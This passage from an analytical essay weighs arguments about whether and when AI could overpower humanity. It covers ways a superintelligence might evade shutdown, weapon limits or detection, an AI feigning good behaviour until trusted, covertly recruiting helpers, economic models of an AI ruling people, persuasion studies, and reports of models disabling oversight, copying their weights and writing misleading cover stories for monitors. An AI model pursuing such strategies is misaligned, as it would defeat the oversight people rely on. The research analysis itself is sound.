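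The occupation does support the claim that killing can follow control. The occupiers could use the country's population registers, police and railways, and murdered about 102,000 of its roughly 140,000 Jews. An AI that ruled a working economy would have similar advantages, and could also reach the isolated communities discussed in section 5 while ships and aircraft were still running. Its main difficulty would be getting the equivalent of Germany's army.

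### Checkpoints on the way to power

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess the reply that people would have several chances to stop a hostile superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is the shortest: don't build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen. It would therefore want to preserve humanity, at least until the economy was fully automated. It could also do physical harm only if it had access to weapons or other suitable machinery. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. (By 2023 he did see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.)

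Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists offer little protection.

| Checkpoint | How a superintelligence might get past it |
|---|---|
| People supply its energy and chips | It makes money on financial markets and buys what it needs |
| It has no access to weapons | It breaks into military networks |
| The economy still needs human workers | It manipulates companies and public opinion |
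| People can shut it down | It keeps copies elsewhere, or becomes so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos |

These answers depend on the definition of superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues take superiority in virtually all domains to include planning, persuasion and manipulation, and conclude that such a system would probably get around each obstacle.

By definition, a superintelligence would be a far better hacker than any person, but it still couldn't use the internet to enter a launch system that isn't connected to it. Whether that advantage is enough depends on the obstacle, so the analysis partly assumes the power it needs to prove.

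This argument works best against Schmidt's question, because noticing a plot depends on how well the plotter hides it and how well the overseers detect it, and a superintelligence would be much better than people at hiding. It works less well against physical obstacles, such as a lack of robots. It is also much weaker for AI only slightly more capable than the best humans, which would face these obstacles roughly as a talented criminal gang does.

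Richards's point about dependence still holds, but an AI's dependence on people would protect them only from extinction. The German occupiers also needed Dutch farmers and railway workers. An AI that needed human workers would have reason to keep them alive and to control them. Their main defence would be to refuse to work, which would require them to know what the AI was doing and to act together.

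Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, since people make it while they are still in charge. However, they doubt that developers would recognise a dangerous system beforehand, because new abilities have often surprised developers. Everyone capable of building a superintelligence would also have to cooperate. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause, but none of the leading AI companies joined.

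### Waiting to be put in charge

All these checkpoints assume that people would want to stop the AI when it reached them. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 podcast interview, Karnofsky suggests that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to "do absolutely nothing". It would be helpful and honest, and never give anyone reason to suspect it. People would make it more capable and put it in charge of more and more. By the time it acted, it might be writing nearly everyone's software. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks this would leave safety researchers in an almost impossible position, because they would have no bad behaviour to point to.

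This strategy has costs for the AI. Developers replace their models often, so a patient system might lose its job to a successor with different goals. It also relies on other hostile systems to stay quiet. Suppose that twenty AI models secretly want power, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of giving itself away. The chance that all twenty stay hidden for three years is

0.95^(20 × 3) ≈ 5%

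Exposing one model would not remove the danger, but it would give people a strong reason to examine the other nineteen. Hostile models would have much better odds if there were only one or two of them, though they would have less combined power.

Karnofsky guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AIs at different companies having to coordinate. He still thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. He also thinks that if overseers can make takeover nearly impossible while AI is only roughly as capable as people, they can use its work to prepare for more capable systems.

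### Getting rich and getting trusted

An AI that waited would have to gain power through the ordinary economy. Grace gives several reasons why this could be slow. The simplest is that AI systems probably won't be paid. Companies sell what the systems produce, and the proceeds go to the owners, so an AI would have no wages to save and use to buy land or a company, as a person who did the same brilliant work could.

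An AI can gain power from money it controls but does not own. A pension fund's manager directs billions that belong to other people, and an AI that chose a company's suppliers could likewise favour firms that helped it. The owners could dismiss it, as they could a human manager, but they would have to understand its decisions well enough to know when they should. Lack of ownership would therefore limit an AI only as long as owners supervised it and did not simply approve whatever it proposed. An AI could also steal money, though it would risk discovery.

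AI systems also have no legal rights, which Grace thinks would put them at a disadvantage in trade and politics. A cooperative human could hold property and sign contracts for an AI, but could also steal the property. Governments might instead change the law. Grace imagines very persuasive AI systems claiming to be a suffering, oppressed minority, and a constant risk that people will willingly give them power in response. Some of these claims might be true, which would make the decision harder, since the right to own property would help a hostile system as much as a suffering one.

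Distrust is the barrier that competition is most likely to wear down. Grace points out that employers can't verify what an AI values, so even a perfectly loyal system looks risky to them. If it is only slightly better than people with good tools, they may prefer the people. But suppose an AI manager saves a firm £2 million a year and has a 1 per cent annual chance of a betrayal that would cost the firm £50 million. The expected loss is £500,000 a year, so the firm hires it. If the betrayal would also cost the rest of society £500 million, the total expected loss is £5.5 million a year, which exceeds the savings. But the firm wouldn't pay most of that, so it has no financial reason to refuse. Distrust can fade this way even if everyone has estimated the danger correctly, and years of good behaviour would make it fade faster.

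### A world of many AI systems

Timothy B. Lee, whose doubts about robots are described in section 6, expects the economy to prevent a takeover. In an exchange with readers of Understanding AI around the time of GPT-4, one reader quotes Lee's forecast of a "pluralistic and competitive economy" not too different from today's. Lee contrasts this with a "singleton", a single system that takes over the world.

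Lee's reason is that no AI could collect all the valuable knowledge held in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. He thinks that if a stranger started asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably work out what was going on and tell them to stop answering. The need for physical tests (section 3) would also slow an AI down.

The reader who quotes Lee adds that a superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a world full of other AI systems, whose owners would already have fixed the obvious security holes and taken the easy profits. People often imagine it arriving in today's world instead, where it could easily hack computers and make money.

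Another reader replies that even if many companies ran their own controlled AIs, some other AI, which could run millions of copies around the clock, could still take over. A third suggests that a superintelligence could spend a few years manoeuvring people into political office. Lee's argument is stronger against a sudden takeover by one system than against either of these scenarios.

Three developments could undo the protection that Lee describes. Rival companies' AIs might cooperate against people. One developer might get so far ahead that its competitors' systems no longer provided a useful defence. Or the AIs might keep competing while people stopped running the firms, because every firm that let its AI make the decisions did better than those that didn't. Competition stops any one firm from becoming too powerful, but doesn't ensure that humans run the firms. This third outcome would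 resemble the gradual disempowerment described in section 1.

### Why a stronger AI might keep people working

If these barriers fail, an AI with no concern for people could become stronger than all of humanity. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that such an AI might still gain more by leaving people productive. He imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can either buy from the people who own it or steal. He then changes the scenario step by step to make the people's position worse.

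At first, governments can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. If the AI believes the threat, it buys its zinc instead of stealing it. It won't believe the threat if the punishment would harm people more than the theft does. An AI that ran a country's power grid could therefore steal a lot before the government would find it worthwhile to switch it off.

Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory if the local AI takes too much, so it takes less in order to keep that production.

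Then he removes the rivals. People have nowhere to go, but they produce little if they expect to lose everything. The AI therefore has an interest in their prosperity, like a king who lives off his subjects' taxes. Let S be what it gets by taking everything at once, T what it can take each year in tax, and s what it can still take each year after it has ruined the economy. δ is the value it places on a gain next year, as a fraction of the same gain now. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

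T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If the AI could either seize 100 tonnes at once and then get 5 tonnes a year from the ruined economy, or tax people 30 tonnes a year, it would choose the tax as long as it valued a tonne next year at least 0.74 times as much as a tonne now (δ ≥ 0.74). Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that developers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals might remove this protection.

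Finally, he considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving little to steal. If the AI is patient enough to wait for delivery, it does better by paying in advance for zinc that people haven't yet made.

The worst outcome in Thompson's model therefore requires that people can't credibly punish the AI, that they can't escape to a rival, and that the AI cares little about the future. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful, uncaring AI would have nothing to gain from living people. But a population that can't punish its ruler or leave has already suffered a takeover. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient slave-owner would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if that raised their output. His model gives an AI reasons not to destroy people, which makes control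 without killing more likely.

The protection also depends on people being hard to replace. Suppose that after seizing everything, the AI could use robots to produce 40 tonnes a year, more than the 30 tonnes it would collect in tax, so that s is greater than T. Under the formula, δ would then have to be at least 70/60, or about 1.17, which would mean valuing a tonne next year more than a tonne now. Taking everything is therefore better however patient the AI is. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that taxes always bring in more than a ruined economy does. That assumption is reasonable before AI becomes self-sufficient but doubtful afterwards.

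Thompson replies that even an AI better than people at everything might leave zinc production to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. This holds only while people's work is worth more than the land, energy and materials they use. American farms had around 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull ploughs, but feeding them cost more than their work was worth.

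He suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it caused, such as pollution. It is unclear what they could offer a system that needed nothing from them.

Danger can also make a patient AI act like an impatient one. Suppose it values next year's zinc at 99 per cent of this year's, but expects a 30 per cent chance each year that a rival or a revolt will overthrow it. Its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69, which is below the 0.74 in the example, so it takes everything now. So a long lifespan gives an AI a reason to look after its subjects only if it expects to keep ruling them.

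Thompson also treats humanity as a single player. Producing just enough to live on works as a threat only if nearly everyone does it. A miner who stops digging while others keep working loses income and barely affects the AI.

### How well AI persuades

Until machines can do all the physical work, an AI that wanted control would need human helpers, as Cortés did in Mexico. Lee thinks it would be bad at recruiting them. He argues that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and that talking face to face works better than talking by phone, which works better than text. An AI would start with no friends and couldn't meet anyone in person.

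Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested part of this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

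| Human persuaders | Number | Points of agreement they gained | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. No human persuader had an estimated effect greater than the AI's average.

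The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

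In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues also detected no effect on a new decision about donating, made about four and a half months after the first.

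These results are evidence against Lee's view for text conversations between strangers. The experiments did not test whether AI would beat a trusted friend or a person in the same room.

### Persuading people without their noticing

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about a chosen topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied an AI that had to wait for an opening to persuade people. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters had a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but to raise the subject only where this seemed natural. The rest had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive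 conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot had few opportunities, and mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had not seen a mention. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent still never saw a mention of basic income.

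Lack of opportunity only partly explains why covert persuasion had so little effect. Among people who saw the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings saw the arguments over twice as often, but changed their minds no more than others did. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is apparently much less persuasive than a long discussion. The comparison slightly favours open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade.

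On average, users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers changed. They acknowledge that they deliberately restrained the chatbot and didn't train it to be persuasive, so a determined company might achieve more.

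### Finding human helpers

Recruiting helpers differs from changing public opinion because an AI would need a few people to do a great deal. An average shift of 13 points on a policy question is weak evidence of how many people would hand over a password or guard a hidden data centre. The donation experiment is better evidence because it measured an action, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is far easier than committing a crime. However, an AI that talked to a billion people could choose the most willing. If one in a million would help with something serious, it would have a thousand helpers.

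The danger for the AI is that others would report it. Let r be the chance that an approach wins a helper, and d the chance that the person reports it instead. The chance of winning k helpers before anyone makes a report is

(r / (r + d))^k

| Chance of winning a helper | Chance of a report | Ten helpers before the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 4% | 1% | 11% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 61% |

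The percentages are invented, but they show that a secretive AI would gain more from making its requests look harmless than from becoming twice as persuasive. It could offer ordinary pay for an ordinary-looking job, such as installing servers for a company it secretly controlled, and people who saw nothing wrong would not report it. This would not work for plainly criminal tasks, which would require helpers who knew what they were doing and stayed loyal for months. The fading effects in Hackenburg's experiments suggest that the AI would have to keep talking to these helpers.

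An AI could also recruit supporters openly. It could campaign for legal rights, or support a politician who promised to give AI systems more authority, using the long conversations at which AI does best. People would know what it was asking for, so its success would depend on how many of them agreed.

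## How long after human-level AI the danger might come

An AI would need time to recruit helpers, build robots and run more copies of itself, so it could reach human level years before it could overpower humanity. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 would also have to estimate the length of this gap to predict when AI could destroy humanity.

### Three gaps that start on the same date

Suppose that human-level AI arrives in January 2030. The date of the danger then depends on what destroying humanity requires.

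| What it requires | Length of the gap | Date of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A destructive idea just beyond human reach | months | 2030 |
| A large population of AIs | several years | about 2034 |
| Industry that runs without people | a decade or more | 2040 or later |

An AI only slightly better than the best scientists might soon find a destructive idea that they had narrowly missed. The gap between human-level AI and the danger would be the time AI took to improve that much, plus the time to turn the idea into something usable. This scenario has the shortest gap, but it requires assuming the most about the world (see section 1).

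If a takeover requires a large number of AI copies, the AIs have to wait until there are enough chips to run them. At the growth rate in section 2, a few million copies would take about four years to become several hundred million. People might take as long to trust the copies enough to put them in charge of things that matter.

To survive human extinction, AI would need mines, factories and robots that work without people. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not have these within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is fifty years. Both count from their debate, not from the arrival of human-level AI. People are already building robots and automating factories, which may shorten the wait after human-level AI arrives.

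For the same reason, an earlier date for human-level AI can mean a longer gap before the danger. If industry can run without people from 2040, the gap is five years if human-level AI arrives in 2035 and eleven if it arrives in 2029. The danger comes sooner only if the AI speeds up building that industry.

Someone who knew that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 could still be very unsure when AI would become able to destroy humanity. Suppose they gave a 20 per cent chance that a destructive idea is enough, a 50 per cent chance that a large population of AIs is necessary, and a 30 per cent chance that self-sufficient industry is necessary. They would then give a 20 per cent chance that AI could destroy humanity by the end of 2030, and a 70 per cent chance that it could by the end of 2034.

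### AI that improves AI

The usual argument for a short gap is that human-level systems would do the work of AI researchers and produce better systems, which would do the research even faster. Within a year or two, this could lead to a system so far beyond human level that it could overcome a shortage of robots or allies on its own.

Grace accepts that such a feedback loop will exist but points out that loops can run at very different speeds. Technology already helps people improve technology, and this has not produced an explosion. Anyone who is confident of doom therefore needs evidence that this loop is fast.

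A simple calculation shows how much the speed can vary. Suppose researchers double the amount of useful work that AI can get from the same chips, and then double it again. If the first doubling takes a time t, and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

total time = t × (1 − k^n) / (1 − k)

Better AI lowers k by speeding up research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which raises k. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take the following times.

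| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent shorter | 3.2 years |
| The same length | 10 years |
| 30 per cent longer | 43 years |

All three rows describe AI improving AI, but only the top one resembles an explosion.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work on the conquistadors appears in section 4, disagree mainly about how long after human-level AI the danger might come. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which AI uses a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data more and more efficiently, improving by many factors of ten before progress fizzles out. The world might then get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50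 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research during 2027. He expects progress then to speed up so much that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would soon disappear.

There is now some evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel collects several figures in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026):

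- METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI.
- Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.
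- OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

METR's figure is the most useful because it measures progress. OpenAI's measures only how much researchers used AI, and they might have used it seven times as much without learning seven times as much. Anthropic's figure is also easy to misread. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

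Ten years of progress in six months would be twenty times the normal pace. By the same reasoning, AI would have to do 95 per cent of the work instantly to reach that pace. A doubling is far short of this, but if Anthropic's pace kept doubling every year, it would reach twenty times its 2025 level in a little over three more years. METR's result is therefore consistent with both a fast loop that has just begun and a modest one that will soon end. A second measurement in 2027 would be much more informative than the first.

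Patel expects the loop to be fast because of what happened in mathematics. Mathematicians aim for understanding, so solving stated problems is only part of their job, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. But AI companies care far less about theory. They want anything that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could find many such improvements. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Several of those researchers had already seen the value of its main ingredient, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

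The comparison with mathematics is weakest where AI research needs experiments. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a new way to train a large model may require training one on thousands of chips for weeks. If the number of chips stays fixed, AI that proposes ten times as many experiments can't run them all. It has to choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. The agents in section 3 that were given real biology decisions were poor at choosing the next experiment, though this may be harder in biology than in machine learning.

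In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day reports seeing nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel concedes that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which makes them less productive, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. Patel claims only that AI research may need these abilities less than other jobs do. If that is right, AI could speed up its own development before it reached human level in most other work, and much of the feedback would happen before the gap between human-level AI and the danger began.

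### The step from apes to humans

Another argument for a short gap comes from human evolution. Human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, but humans have been to the Moon. If a small change in the brain made such a difference, a similarly small change to AI might take it from human level to something unimaginably superior.

Grace has two objections. Some of the changes that separate humans from other apes may have helped people communicate and so build up shared knowledge. AI already learns from that knowledge, so it can't gain the same advantage again. Humans may instead have gained some powerful improvement in thinking itself, but there is no reason to expect AI researchers to find a similar one just as their systems reach human level. They might find it years earlier or decades later.

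Human history supports the point about communication. People with brains much like ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time lived in small bands with stone tools. Their power grew enormously in the last few thousand years, though their brains hardly changed. Even if the change in the brain made this possible, the results took a very long time to appear. AI would not need as long, since it can read what people wrote down, but the comparison with apes gives no reason to expect a gap of weeks.

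Progress in AI itself is better evidence, because it shows how long machines take to pass through the range of human ability. In chess they took about four decades to go from amateur to world champion. In mathematics, by Patel's account, they took about two years, going from barely solving any problems from a high-school competition in 2024 to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026.

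If AI improves at other kinds of thinking as it has at mathematics, it would not stay only slightly superhuman for long. Grace wrote in 2022 that she knew of no strong reason to expect very fast growth around human level. AI's results in mathematics have weakened that position, but they have not refuted it, because mathematics offers instant, reliable feedback, and persuasion, strategy and laboratory work do not.

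### A threshold that moves

The gap also depends on how capable AI has to be to win, which can change as AI improves because people get better tools too. Grace therefore calls human-level capability "a moving target". She asks what advantages an AI agent would keep over a person who had equally capable AI tools, and finds three. Such tools might not exist, if developers can't build systems that capable without giving them goals. An agent can keep its final aim in view at every step, unlike a tool that does only one part of a job. And people use a tool less smoothly than they use their own minds.

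Grace thinks the last of these matters mainly for small, quick tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than someone who needs a calculator. But they won't make better decisions about a mortgage, because anyone will fetch a calculator for that. In a conflict, an AI agent would have its largest advantage in exchanges that last seconds, such as an attack on a computer network. Its advantage would be smaller in a struggle over months, when defenders could consult their own AI before each decision.

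Critics of Grace reply that better tools only delay the danger. They argue that developers will not stop at slightly superhuman AI, because people want things that are extremely hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease. Competition makes goals even harder, because if one party has an AI that is very good at placing political advertisements, its opponent needs a better one to win the election. Eventually someone will want a job done that is harder than overpowering humanity, and will build an AI that can do it. On this view, that AI could take over even if the first superhuman systems could not.

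These critics overlook how the world will change before such an AI exists. Some possible AI could certainly have taken over the world of 2022, but by the time anyone builds it, people will have had years of practice at controlling AI and will have other AI systems to help them. Weapons have similarly made each soldier more powerful over the centuries. Pizarro needed 168 men to begin his conquest of the Incas, and a modern army could probably do it with far fewer. Yet no soldier today could take even a small city alone, because the defenders have modern weapons too.

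Weapons improved slowly enough for other armies to copy them, but AI might improve much faster than people learn to control it. An AI could also make a million copies of itself, which no soldier can do. If AI does improve that fast, people's safety would depend largely on how well they can use AI to supervise AI. Nobody has tested this with systems more capable than their supervisors at every task.

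The disagreement is about relative speed. Suppose AI is a distance D below the level it needs for a takeover. If AI gains a points of capability a year and the threshold rises by h points a year, it will reach the threshold after

years = D / (a − h)

Nobody has defined a unit for these points, but the formula shows how sensitive the date is to the assumptions. The table assumes that AI starts 30 points short and gains 10 points a year.

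| Yearly change in the threshold | Years until AI can take over |
|---|---|
| Falls by 5 points | 2 |
| Stays the same | 3 |
| Rises by 5 points | 6 |
| Rises by 8 points | 15 |
| Rises by 10 points | never |

When defences improve nearly as fast as AI does, a small change in either speed moves the date by many years.

The top row matters because people can lower the threshold themselves. Every army that lets AI control its drones and every power company that lets AI run its grid makes a takeover easier for an AI of any given ability. Defences can also fall behind if a company keeps its strongest model to itself, because banks and hospitals then have to defend themselves with older ones.

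### Where things stood in late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which came out in February, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is close to what takeover means here. It would require three things:

- **Capability.** AI must be able to undermine human control, for example by hiding its behaviour, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down.
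- **Propensity.** It must tend to use these abilities harmfully.
- **Opportunity.** People must have deployed it where it has access to important systems and permission to act.

According to the report, AI showed early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at a high enough level. In laboratory tests, models had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably complete every step of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks of a company that rents out computers. Agents also lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected events.

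That judgement may have quickly become outdated. The length of tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.7-fold between February and December.

In September, the UN Scientific Panel on AI, an independent group of 40 experts, reached a more worried conclusion in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The report concerns an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

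These are the same three conditions, but the incident was far from a takeover, since people stopped it. The panel also uses a weaker definition of losing control, which applies when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if only for an afternoon. The immediate lesson the panel drew was that people had neglected basic computer security, which suggests that better-defended systems might have withstood the incident. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

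Two months later, Mills (2026) reported on the companies' internal models in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed it would be safe to release them. The sources called the models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These models were not superintelligent in the sense used here, because they had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

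The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no test results that would show how hard the models were to contain. Escaping a test environment is also much easier than overpowering humanity, because it takes no robots, allies or factories. The reports of hidden reasoning matter more for the length of the gap. If overseers can't tell what a model is planning, they lose much of the experience that would otherwise raise the threshold, and a model could become capable of a takeover without their noticing.

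Some of the companies' employees think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. There is also a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Internal use would deny a hostile model access to a billion users, but it would also put the model to work on AI research inside the organisation best placed to run millions of copies of it.

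### Which date each forecast concerns

Published forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Patel's essay has "superintelligence by 2030" in its subtitle, but the text predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In the terms used here, that is superhuman AI, and it might be far from able to defeat all those experts together. Patel also expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

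Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a 1 in 3 chance that, unless development slows down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

| Forecaster, November 2026 | Forecast | What it dates |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years | automated AI research |
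| Patel | Equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 | superhuman AI |
| Erdil | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert before 2029 | superhuman AI, by one route |
| Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | AI that can do all human work |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of the same explosion before 2029 | superhuman AI, by one route |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 chance within a year of AI able to overthrow the government | roughly, takeover-capable AI |

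Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is possible but unlikely. He puts full automation, which is much closer to what self-sufficient AI needs, more than a decade away. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. According to Patel, they still agree that 20 and 50 per cent are not hugely different, and that either figure is high enough to need a serious plan.

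Christiano's forecast implies that AI could go from today's systems to overthrowing a government within twelve months, which leaves almost no time between human-level AI and the danger. Factories could make only a small fraction of the robots that section 6 describes in that time, so the AI would have to rely on people or on machines they had already built. Overthrowing one government is also easier than gaining control that nobody in the world can reverse. Someone could agree with Christiano about the next year and with Lee about the next fifty, and conclude that AI may be able to seize power long before it could do without people.

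Experts recently underestimated AI in mathematics and overestimated it in the biology trial that section 5 describes. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he changed that view within three months. These errors suggest equal caution about late dates for AI that thinks better than people and early dates for anything that needs work in laboratories or factories. If both corrections are right, the gap between human-level AI and self-sufficient AI is longer than most single forecasts imply.

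### What a probability of doom contains

Many public figures have given a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99 per cent, and Elon Musk around 20 per cent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given between 10 and 20 per cent, though he says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

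As section 1 explains, such numbers cover different outcomes and combine the chance that AI could destroy humanity with the chance that it would try. Many also don't specify a period, which can matter more than anything else. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent after ten years, 63 per cent after a century and 99.99 per cent after some 920 years. Two people who agreed about the risk in every year could therefore publish figures of 10 and 99.99 per cent because they chose different periods.

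In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and in 82 per cent of pairs the conclusions contradicted each other. They then used the models to look for the root disagreements in those pairs, meaning the ones that would remain if all the others disappeared.

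| Kind of claim | Share of everything the speakers argued from | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest was about definitions. Speakers on both sides mostly accepted the same facts and agreed that extinction would be terrible, but they disagreed about how AI will develop and what will follow from it.

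Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the arguments they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues had two people check 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither found anything that the models had made up. That check covered the extraction but not the harder task of deciding where two arguments diverge. But in a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months of discussion, the experts also differed more over causes and forecasts than over values.

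A low p(doom) is weak evidence of how capable someone expects AI to be, because the optimists' arguments were not all about capability. Ten speakers made the most common one, which does concern capability, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another was that AI lacks the drives that would make it want to harm people, because humans design it and evolution did not shape it. Someone who relied only on the second argument could expect AI capable of takeover next year and still give a very low p(doom).

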